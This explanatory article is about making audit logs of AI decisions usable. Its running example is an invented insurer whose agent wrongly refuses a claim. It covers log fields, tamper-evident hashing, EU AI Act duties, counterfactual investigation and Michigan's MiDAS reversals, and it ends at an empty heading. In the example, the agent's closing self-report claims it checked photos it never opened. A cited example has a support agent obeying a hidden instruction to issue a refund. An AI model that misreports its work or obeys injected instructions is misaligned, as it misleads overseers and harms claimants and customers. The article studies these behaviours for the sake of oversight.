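# Audit Logs for AI Decisions: Who Reads Them, and How to Make Them Usable

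## What a decision log is and who might read it

An audit log is a time-ordered record that software makes automatically of what a system received, did and decided, so that other people can check it later. Such logs began in computer security. They matter for AI because AI systems now decide insurance claims, rank job applicants and, as agents, carry out whole tasks by planning steps and calling other programs. When such a system turns somebody down, the log may be the only way to find out what happened, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require some systems to keep logs. Even a complete log has no effect until somebody reads it, understands it and notices what is wrong.

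The question of who reads audit logs came up early in computer security. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. of one customer's machines, found that the audit trails had grown out of billing records and that most of the reports went to data-processing staff, not to the people who used or sponsored the applications. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* later set out good practice for US systems that process classified information. Proposals to apply the idea to AI followed decades afterwards. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder so that investigators can find out why and how a robot caused an accident. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made the same comparison, judged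 that audit trails were not yet a mature mechanism for AI, and asked standards bodies to write requirements for safety-critical uses. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) shifted the emphasis from accidents to everyday decisions about people, with record-keeping that supports review of both single decisions and the whole process.

### One refused claim

The running example is an invented insurer, with invented figures, that uses AI to decide 20,000 home insurance claims a month. Real insurers also automate claims. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

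One of the invented insurer's policyholders claims €1,840 because water has ruined her kitchen floor. Her policy covers a sudden escape of water but not a slow leak. An AI agent recommends refusal, an employee approves it, and the logging software stores these entries, shortened here:

| No. | Time | Entry | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Claim received: water damage, €1,840. Attachments: form, 4 photos, plumber's report (2 pages). | What the claimant sent, and that the report had two pages. |
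| 2 | 09:14:03 | Agent started: model version 3.2, instruction set 17. | Which version handled the claim, and so which other claims may share a fault. |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Tool call: policy lookup. Result: policy active; clause 4.1 covers sudden escape of water; clause 4.2 excludes gradual leaks. | The rule. Everything turns on "sudden" or "gradual". |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | Tool call: document reader, plumber's report. Result: text of 1 page, "staining around the joint, probably of some age". | The agent received half of the report. |
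| 5 | 09:14:11 | Tool call: fraud check. Result: score 0.08, below the threshold of 0.60. | The fraud check gave no ground for refusal. |
| 6 | 09:14:15 | Displayed reasoning: "Old staining indicates a slow leak." Recommendation: refuse, clause 4.2. | The ground for refusal and the evidence the agent cited for it. |
| 7 | 09:14:16 | Closing message to claims handler: "I checked the policy, the photos and the plumber's report. The damage is gradual, so clause 4.2 applies." | What the agent told the employee. |
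| 8 | 09:31:40 | Handler approves after 11 seconds, record unopened. System sends refusal letter; 30 days to appeal. | Who approved the refusal, how quickly, and how long the claimant has to respond. |

These eight entries make up the decision record, which collects all the log entries for one decision. They come from a far larger audit log, which also holds the entries for every other claim, interleaved by time, and entries for events that belong to no claim, such as the installation of a new model version. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *audit log* in the same broad sense, as "a chronological record of system activities". Collecting the entries for one decision takes work, and if they do not carry a claim number, the insurer may be unable to produce the decision record even if it has logged every event.

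Entries 3 to 6 are the trace, the part of an agent's record that lists, in order, its tool calls, their results and any reasoning it displayed. The logging software records the tool calls and results as they happen. The agent wrote the reasoning in entry 6, which may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

The closing message in entry 7 is a self-report, and here the agent wrote every word. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its study of coding agents on this difference in authorship, and finds that a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. The invented message in entry 7 has a different fault, because it mentions photos that the agent never opened, as far as the log shows. An employee may see only text like this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an Australian system for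 food-spoilage claims in which separate agents check coverage, weather and fraud and calculate the payout. An "audit agent" then summarizes their decisions for the person who decides on payment. Despite its name, the audit agent gives that person another piece of AI-written text rather than an audit log.

The letter to the claimant contains an explanation, which is an account, written for a particular reader, of why a decision came out as it did: "We cannot pay because the damage developed gradually, which clause 4.2 of your policy excludes." *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes from English legal scholarship a distinction between explaining how a decision came about and giving the reasons for it. The letter only gives reasons. To explain how the decision came about, it would have had to mention that the document reader returned one page out of two.

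On that page, the plumber states that a pipe joint split the evening before, so the damage was sudden and the refusal is wrong. The letter and the closing message give no hint of this. A reader who compares entries 1 and 4 can see that something may be wrong, but still has to open the plumber's report to learn what the agent missed.

### Who might open the record

| Reader | Question | Entries to start from |
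|---|---|---|
| The person affected (the claimant) | Can I contest this? | 1, 4, 8 |
| The employee who acts on the output (the claims handler) | Should I accept it? | 1, 4, 6 |
| The developer | What broke? | 2, 4 |
| The internal auditor | Did we follow our own rules, here and in similar claims? | 2, 5, 8 |
| The regulator or court | Was the decision lawful, on the grounds given at the time? | 3, 6, 8 |

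*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) also lists five groups, but the claimant and the handler would both most naturally count as "end users". An insurer has good reason to treat them separately. The handler has other cases waiting and must answer before the letter goes out, while the claimant has €1,840 at stake and asks afterwards. She also knows things nobody at the insurer knows. She has seen both pages of the plumber's report, so one look at entry 4 could be enough for her.

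It is less clear whether anyone will let the claimant see the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build interfaces "that let end users inspect what the agent did on their behalf". Taken literally, that advice excludes her, because this agent acts on behalf of the insurer.

Developers read logs to fix problems, and they take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee agents that write software. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A claims handler with less expertise will probably take shortcuts too, though interviews with 17 people cannot establish how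 common this is.

An internal auditor soon needs information that the record of a single decision does not contain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which model version was serving customers at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who approved the deployment. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads in many organisations. The insurer's auditor would start from entry 2 and ask who approved version 3.2, which none of the eight entries records.

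When a reason was given matters a great deal to a regulator or court. Brandes notes that under US administrative law, a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. That rule binds public agencies, not private insurers, but the worry about reasons added after the fact applies to both. If the insurer answered a complaint by citing an unpaid premium for the first time, a dated record would show that clause 4.2 was its only ground when it made the decision. Supervisors have begun to ask for such records. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, includes record-keeping in its opinion on how insurers should govern AI.

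A log that suits one of these readers can fail another. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that most agent traces mainly serve debugging. A tool history may show that a message was sent but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract it. The invented record has the same gap, because a developer could find the fault from entries 1 and 4, but the claimant would not find the name of anyone who could reverse the refusal. Logging everything is a poor remedy because it exposes private data to people who don't need it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* and Raza and colleagues propose much the same solution, which is to keep one common record and derive from it a separate view for each kind of reader.

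### Inspectability and inspection

A decision is inspectable if someone could examine it, whether or not anyone does. Inspecting it means examining its record closely enough to find an error in it. The refused claim was inspectable as soon as the software wrote entry 8, but nobody had inspected it.

In computer security, *A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) makes a similar distinction between logging, which is making a record, and auditing, which is analysing it. In its example, a guard signs people in and out of a building, and the sign-in sheet is the log. At the end of the day, a clerk removes everyone who both entered and left, checks whether the people still inside have permission to stay, and calls the security office if one of them does not. If the clerk stays at home, the sheet is just as complete, but nobody checks it and an intruder can spend the night in the building.

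*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *auditability*, a property of an AI agent system, from *auditing*, the process of reconstructing and checking what the system did. Its central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. But an auditable system may never be audited. An insurer might describe its decisions as "fully auditable" because of what its software makes possible, even if nobody has checked them.

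Even a careful reader can fail if the log is poor. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data returned, so an auditor knows the call happened but cannot reconstruct it. If entry 4 had read only "plumber's report processed", a handler could have studied the record for an hour without finding any sign of the missing page. Better logging would fix that problem, but it would not have helped the handler who approved the refusal in 11 seconds.

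Being able to inspect a decision log has some value even when nobody reads it routinely, because the record is there if the claimant complains. But she will complain only if she suspects a mistake, and the letter gives her little reason to suspect one.

Inspection also takes time. The insurer makes 20,000 decisions a month, of which 2%, or 400, are wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A full decision record, including the documents and policy text omitted from the table above, takes 6 minutes to read. Reading all of them would take 2,000 hours a month, or the full time of 12 to 13 employees working about 160 hours each. If they recognised every error, they would find on average one wrong decision in every 50 records, or one for every five hours of reading. If each claimant read her own record instead, each would spend six minutes.

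## Deciding what to record

An organisation can decide what to log by asking whether a stranger could reconstruct a decision from its record a year later. The stranger would need to know what the system received, which version was running, what it produced, who approved the result and under what authority. By then the handler may have left and the developer may have replaced the model, so the stranger has only the record to go on. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) describes an exercise based on much the same questions, in which an organisation has to produce the record of one case on demand, including anything that changed after the decision.

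### The fields, and what goes wrong without them

| Field | What to store | What happens to the refused claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number and time | Both, on every entry | Nobody can gather the entries or put them in order. |
| Inputs | The documents as received, or a reference and a hash (explained below) | Nobody can tell that the plumber's report had a second page. |
| Version | Model, instructions and settings | The insurer cannot find other claims with the same fault, or rerun this one. |
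| Retrieved documents | The policy wording the agent received | If the insurer has since reworded clause 4.2, the stranger applies the wrong rule. |
| Tool calls and results | The request and everything that came back | A fault in the document reader looks like a mistake by the model. |
| Output | The recommendation and the letter | The insurer cannot prove which ground it gave. |
| Confidence | The system's figure, if it produces one | A borderline refusal looks like a clear one. |
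| Human action | Who acted, when, what they opened and what they changed | An 11-second approval looks like a careful review. |
| Permission | The rule or person that authorised the action | Nobody can tell whether this handler was entitled to refuse the claim. |

Published lists overlap with this one but include much more. The record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists 19 kinds of information. Some of these, such as processor load and error rates, help engineers more than they help the stranger. AESIA advises organisations to decide why they need a record before they choose its fields. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from the non-profit OWASP that focuses on approvals. For security-critical actions that an AI system takes proactively, the standard calls for a record of the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the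 outcome.

The eight entries for the refused claim would fail the stranger's test. Entry 8, "Handler approves", doesn't include the handler's name or any evidence of their authority, and entry 3 contains a paraphrase of the policy clauses instead of their wording. The record also lacks a confidence figure for the refusal, though that matters less. A language model can write "95% confident" without being right 95% of the time, so the figure is useful only if somebody has compared earlier figures with the outcomes of those cases.

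Permission is the hardest field to fill in afterwards. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) proposes standard labels for the steps in an agent's trace. A customer's reply can supply a value, make a choice or authorise a pending change, and the trace often contains nothing that separates these, so the label for such a step cannot establish that the customer gave explicit authorisation. Similarly, a handler who clicks "approve" may agree with the refusal or may only want to move on to the next claim. Later analysis cannot determine which, so the handler has to record it on the approval screen. The software also has to store the rule that lets this handler refuse a claim of this size. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects to companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It counts as evidence the named reviewer, that person's decision authority and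 a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Some logs do not even include the user's name. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a development team that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing AI systems, partly for debugging and partly to comply with the AI Act. The log identified the client organisation that used the system but not the individual user. Identifying individuals would have required changing the login and logging software and might have conflicted with data privacy.

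Keeping the claim number on every log entry is harder when several agents share the work. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then captures the complete decision. An insurer can put the claim number on every entry in its own systems, but if an outside company runs the fraud check, the contract has to require that company to record the number too. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), workflows that cross company boundaries have no shared way to bring the evidence together.

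### What a full record costs

Suppose an average claim has 12 megabytes of photos and documents and 60 kilobytes of log text. With 20,000 claims a month, the insurer would accumulate about 2.9 terabytes a year if it copied everything into the log, and about 14 gigabytes if it stored only text. An ordinary hard disk can hold either amount, so storage is a weak reason for this insurer to leave things out, although it would matter more for a system that processes video. Logging can also slow a system down and make it more complex, as the introduction to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging, acknowledges. Recording only a sample of claims would save money, but *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats sampling as a gap in itself.

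Instead of copying the plumber's report into the log, the insurer can store a pointer, which is a reference to the file in its claims system. Pointers save space and keep private documents in one place, but they fail if somebody deletes or replaces the file. To make a replacement detectable, the insurer can also log a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash, so the stranger can use the hash to confirm that the file is the document the claimant sent. The stranger can't read the document from the hash alone, so this method works well provided the insurer keeps the file as long as it keeps the log.

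The log should, however, hold the full text of tool results, because usually no other system stores them. Entry 4 contains the one page of text that the document reader returned. If the insurer had kept only a pointer to the original PDF, an investigator might run the reader again after a software update, get both pages and wrongly conclude that the agent had seen both.

Full records also expose people. The claimant's photos show the inside of her home, and the approval times show how fast each handler works. The draft logging standard provides for de-identification, or removing the link between the data and the person. If the insurer removed that link for good, it could not find the claimant's record when she asked for it, so it would do better to keep names in a separate file under stricter access rules. AESIA also recommends recording who opened a record, with what permission and when.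 This protects the claimant's privacy, and the insurer needs it to find out whether anyone reads the log.

The retention period should depend on how late somebody might need the record. The claimant has 30 days to appeal to the insurer, but she could take the decision to court long after that. AESIA advises organisations to weigh their own need for a record against data protection and other law, to authorise and document every deletion, and to keep anything involved in a legal case until someone authorises its destruction. The AI Act's general minimum of six months is too short for an outsider who needs the record a year later.

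### Protecting the log against later changes

An employee who wanted to hide the document reader's failure could change "1 page" to "2 pages" in entry 4. Hash chaining makes such a change detectable. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Real hash functions work on the whole text of an entry, but a simplified one can show the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds one number from the new entry and keeps the last two digits. In this example, entry 3 has the fingerprint 25.

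| Entry | Number used | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change to entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pages returned: 1, later changed to 2 | 7 × 25 + 1 = 176 → **76** | 7 × 25 + 2 = 177 → **77** |
| 5 | Fraud score 0.08, used as 8 | 7 × 76 + 8 = 540 → **40** | 7 × 77 + 8 = 547 → **47** |
| 6 | Clause 4.2, used as 42 | 7 × 40 + 42 = 322 → **22** | 7 × 47 + 42 = 371 → **71** |

If the employee changes only the page count, entry 4 no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 76. If the employee then replaces 76 with 77, entry 5 no longer matches its own fingerprint, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with control of the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the insurer should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its external auditor. If the auditor holds 22 and the insurer's log now shows 71 for the same entry, somebody has altered the log.

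The toy function is easy to cheat, because 101 pages would give the same fingerprint as 1. Cryptographers design real functions such as SHA-256 so that finding a second text with the same fingerprint is infeasible. But no hash can show that an entry was true when it was recorded. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a logging platform that stores hashes of inputs and outputs, says that the stored evidence faithfully represents the original interaction. The hashes can reveal only changes made after the software calculates them. If the document reader had wrongly reported two pages, the chain would have preserved the wrong number.

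Chaining can also conflict with deleting personal data. If the plumber's report were part of a chained entry, deleting it would break every later check. If the insurer stores the report in a separate file and puts only its hash in the chain, it can delete the file and leave the chain intact.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider (the organisation that built the system) after the sale and by the deployer (the organisation that uses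 the system in its work).

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article lists no fields for other high-risk systems, so *ComplianceAtlas* is interpreting the law when it treats an operator's ID or a risk flag as mandatory.

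Article 19(1) requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. If a supplier holds the logs on its own servers, the deployer may have no duty to keep them and no copy to show a stranger, unless its contract gives it access.

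None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex publishes, sets two starting dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including the ranking of job applicants.
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that buys an applicant-ranking system in November 2027 and never significantly changes it might therefore never have to meet Article 12. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

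The logging duties probably would not apply to the invented insurer, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention home insurance claims. EIOPA's opinion is more relevant to the insurer because it deals with insurers' use of AI more widely.

### The unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open, and neither is final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had just become a final draft, the last stage before publication. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it at that stage. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date on its project page.

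In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to make the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* page now gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the first logging duties begin. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a standard against the Act before the Official Journal lists it. Providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act only after that listing.

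The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, an event code, the recorded data and a severity level. It groups the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and tells organisations to choose events by risk. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The document reader's failure, for example, produced no error message, so an insurer that logged only errors and anomalies would have missed it.

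prEN 18229-1 makes the provider decide how much traceability a system needs. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify two things: that it matched the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. The stranger's test asks for more. A system can run exactly as its provider intended and still refuse a valid claim, and the definition does not mention the person whose claim it was.

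Older guides can mislead readers about what prEN 18229-1 covers. AESIA's guide and VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describe it as covering more than logging, but human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN (2026) invited comments on that draft until 7 October.

### The human side of the workflow

Most of the fields so far concern the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that where people and high-risk AI systems work together, a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough to meet Article 12. In its view, many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people and systems divide the work and understand each other. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum record of six items. Applied to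 the refused claim, they might look like this:

| Item | In the refused claim |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | At 09:31:40 the agent's recommendation became the insurer's decision. |
| Declared and observed role | On paper the agent recommends. If handlers approve nearly everything within seconds, in practice it decides. |
| Oversight checkpoints | One approval, after 11 seconds, with the record unopened. |
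| Repair episodes (someone notices and corrects a misunderstanding) | None. |
| Grounding signals (signs of a shared understanding) | No sign of whether the handler knew that "checked the plumber's report" meant one page of two. |
| Final decision ownership | A handler whose name is missing. |

The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. These examples make the gap plausible but do not show that reviewers who have the extra record catch more errors.

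The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. Article 12 requires a log to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers did not require it everywhere. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record, and relies instead on Article 14, the separate duty to make effective human oversight possible. A log that cannot show whether a person could have understood the recommendation and intervened is poor evidence of oversight, even if it technically meets the duty to record.

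Six more items make a longer record, and people already leave the present one unopened, but nobody has to read an item that software can filter. If the additions took one minute per record to read, reading them in all 20,000 records would take another 333 hours a month, or the full time of about two employees. The insurer could instead use software to list every refusal approved in under 15 seconds with the record unopened, and the claimant's would be on the list. Authority transitions, checkpoints and ownership suit this approach because software can record them as they happen. Grounding and the observed role usually require somebody to interpret the exchange, which takes time and produces an opinion rather than a record. An organisation with limited time should therefore start with the items that software can capture.

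### Events and reasons

Even a complete record of events does not contain the reasons for a decision. Entry 5 shows a fraud score of 0.08 and entry 6 a recommendation to refuse, but a reader cannot tell from their order whether the score affected the recommendation. An insurer that has to explain a refusal to the claimant needs a record of the reasons as well as the steps.

There are good grounds for storing the agent's displayed reasoning, but it may not fill the gap. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for long-term records of agents' conversations, cites a growing need to understand an agent's chain of thought after the event. But a language model generates this reasoning piece by piece, as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the words describe the computation behind the recommendation. Entry 6 therefore can't show whether the staining led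 to the recommendation. The agent may have recommended refusal because the claim resembled others that ended in refusal, and then written "Old staining indicates a slow leak" because that sentence suits a refusal.

An investigator can test the stated reason by removing the remark about staining from the plumber's report and running the same version many times, because a model's answers can vary. If the agent still recommends refusal in 19 runs out of 20, the staining was probably not decisive. If it recommends payment in most runs, that supports the stated reason. The test requires the exact inputs, instructions and settings, and a supplier that still offers the old model.

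People's stated reasons need the same caution. The platform in *Traccia* stores reviewers' comments along with their approvals, and a handler could type "checked, agree" in a few seconds without opening the record. The 11 seconds the software measured are better evidence of what the handler did.

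## Using the log to investigate past decisions

Suppose the claimant appeals after 20 days and encloses both pages of the plumber's report, which gives the insurer a reason to open her record. An investigator can use that record and a series of reruns to work out why the agent recommended refusal, but needs the whole audit log to find out how many other claimants received the same wrong answer.

### Investigating one decision

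1. Fix the question. "What went wrong?" is too vague to test. "Would the agent have recommended payment if it had received both pages?" has an answer.
2. Gather the record: every entry with the claim number, the original files, and entries that belong to no claim but may have affected this one, such as software installed that week. Check the files against their hashes.
3. Rebuild the inputs and the version. Load model 3.2, instruction set 17 and the tool results exactly as the software logged them. Disconnect anything that sends letters or pays money.
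4. Rerun the case unchanged, many times. If most runs end in payment, either the rebuilt case lacks something or the original refusal was an unlikely draw.
5. Change one input at a time and leave the rest alone.
6. Separate the first error from its consequences by asking at which steps a correction would have changed the outcome.

For the refused claim, steps 4 and 5 might produce these invented results:

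| Change to the case | Recommendations to refuse, in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Remove the remark about staining | 8 |
| Add the four photos | 18 |
| Raise the fraud score from 0.08 to 0.50 | 19 |
| Add page 2 of the plumber's report | 1 |

The missing page explains the refusal. The remark about staining also mattered, which supports the reason the agent gave. The unopened photos did not cause the refusal, since a difference between 18 and 19 runs could easily be chance.

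Someone who only read the record could have blamed the skipped photos. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. They cite an analysis of 150 traces in which failures to verify results also appeared frequently in successful runs. Similarly, this agent may also skip the photos in claims it pays.

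Which error counts as the first depends on whose actions the investigator considers. *ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Here, the wrong refusal would have been prevented if the document reader had returned both pages in entry 4, the agent had recommended payment in entry 6, or the handler had declined to approve the refusal in entry 8. Entry 4 is the earliest, and the later errors follow from it. But *ReCast* considers only the model's own actions, which excludes the document reader because it is a tool. The investigator would then have to blame the agent, perhaps for not asking about the second page. An insurer that wants to prevent further wrong refusals should consider tools and people as well.

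*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the step that does the harm is usually not the step that decided on it. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then carries out that decision by calling the refund tool. Shah's method keeps everything before a chosen step as it happened, makes the model take that step again many times, and lets each run continue to the end.

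That method can mislead, because rerunning an early step also reruns every later one. An irrelevant early step can then seem important just because the decisive step came out differently the next time. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where rerunning still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the refused claim, rerunning the agent's decisions rarely helps because the agent still has only one page, so the cause is what the agent received rather than an unlucky choice.

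Sometimes two faults cause harm only together. Suppose an attentive handler would have noticed the missing page. Correcting the document reader would then have prevented the refusal, and so would correcting the handler, so each looks 100% responsible and the shares add up to 200%. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the faults back in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

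| Order in which the faults return | Added by the reader's fault | Added by the handler's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, then handler | 0 | 1 |
| Handler, then reader | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a simulated case with two jointly necessary faults, Shah's program assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and the total came to 0.909, against a correct value of 0.91. This confirms the arithmetic for a case with a known answer. The method is harder to apply to the insurer, which can rerun the model but not the handler, so the claim about an attentive handler remains an assumption.

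Eight entries are easy to work through by hand, but agent traces can run to hundreds of steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing them manually as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Language models can do a first reading, but they also make errors. If the software logs which earlier results each step used, as the system in *CausalFlow* (2026) does, an investigator can start from the harmful action and work backwards. *CausalFlow* also tests repairs to find the smallest change that still succeeds when the later steps run again. For the insurer, the repair might be a rule that stops any claim in which the document reader returns fewer pages than the claimant sent.

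### Investigating many decisions

Once the investigator knows about the missing page, a search of the whole log can list every claim in which entries 1 and 4 disagree about the number of pages. This is cheap and finds everyone affected by that fault, but it finds no other fault. A broader investigation has four steps:

1. Define the population before looking at any results: which decisions, from which dates, with which outcomes. Include paid claims as well as refusals.
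2. Compare outcomes by group and by period.
3. Look for changes after each update to the system.
4. Re-decide a random sample by hand.

Suppose the insurer installed an update on the 10th of a 30-day month, and the refusal rate rose from 12% to 15%. With this many claims, chance would typically move the difference by only about half a percentage point, so the rise needs another explanation. The update may have made the system stricter. Or a cold spell may have burst pipes and brought in more water claims, which the insurer refuses more often anyway. The overall rates fit either explanation:

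| Claims refused | Before the 10th | From the 10th, if the mix changed | From the 10th, if the update changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage | 288 of 1,200 (24%) | 1,344 of 5,600 (24%) | 1,092 of 2,800 (39%) |
| All other claims | 432 of 4,800 (9%) | 756 of 8,400 (9%) | 1,008 of 11,200 (9%) |
| Total | 720 of 6,000 (12%) | 2,100 of 14,000 (15%) | 2,100 of 14,000 (15%) |

Comparing refusal rates within each type of claim shows whether the mix of claims changed or the update changed decisions. If only the mix changed, the refusal rate for water claims would not have risen. In this example, the insurer finds that it rose from 24% to 39%, which indicates that the update changed decisions.

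It would have learned much less from the share of refusals that concern water damage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem with data from a safety benchmark for agents, where 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through replies from outside services. That figure mostly reflected the benchmark's design rather than any special danger in such replies, because the designers had delivered the attack that way in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify.

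Even the comparison within types can mislead, because the water claims that arrived after the 10th may have included more slow leaks. The safest comparison puts the same claims through the old and the new system. The log entry for the installation lists two changes, a new model (3.2 in place of 3.1) and a new document reader. The investigator takes 1,000 of the later water claims and runs them from the original files in all four combinations:

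| Refusals among the same 1,000 claims | Old document reader | New document reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3.1 | 240 | 385 |
| Model 3.2 | 244 | 390 |

The mix is identical in every cell, so it cannot explain the differences. The new reader adds about 145 refusals and the new model about five. The investigator has to start from the original files here, not from the logged tool results used to investigate a single claim, because both models would have refused about equally often on the logged one-page texts and the update would have looked harmless.

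These rates don't show which version was right, because the old system may have been paying for slow leaks. To find out, experienced handlers re-decide a random 100 of the 1,092 water refusals from the original documents, without seeing the agent's recommendation. At six minutes each, this takes ten hours. If they would have paid 25 of the 100, about 270 of the 1,092 refusals were wrong, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from roughly 190 to 370. The insurer should sample paid claims in the same way to find any it should have refused.

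Three real investigations used parts of these procedures. None began with a routine log review, but these cases are a biased selection because errors that companies catch quietly seldom reach the news.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used MiDAS, software that predates modern language models, to identify unemployment-benefit fraud and impose penalties. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency reopened the cases after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for an inquiry. It did most of the first round of reviews in 2016, several months to about three years after the decisions. According to the Associated Press (2017), the agency reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned the fraud findings in 20,965 of them, or 93%.

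Levin then called for a review of all the remaining cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, and the agency extended its work to findings that had involved its staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency first reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
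|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final reversal rate for computer-only findings was below the 93% of the first round, which suggests that the first cases were not a representative sample. The table also doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases that reached them may have been different from the start. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so by its account most "wrong" findings were wrong about intent.

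The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives wage averaging as the reason for 72% of 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. The agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks, and so to have been working while claiming. An investigator who rebuilt one such case could have found the fault and searched for others like it.

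Appeal results were already a warning by February 2016, when Michigan's auditor general found that only 8% of appeals over computer-determined fraud ended with the finding affirmed, the Associated Press reported. But few people appealed; the agency counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total. The records may also have been thin. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that when people challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for them. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

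### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

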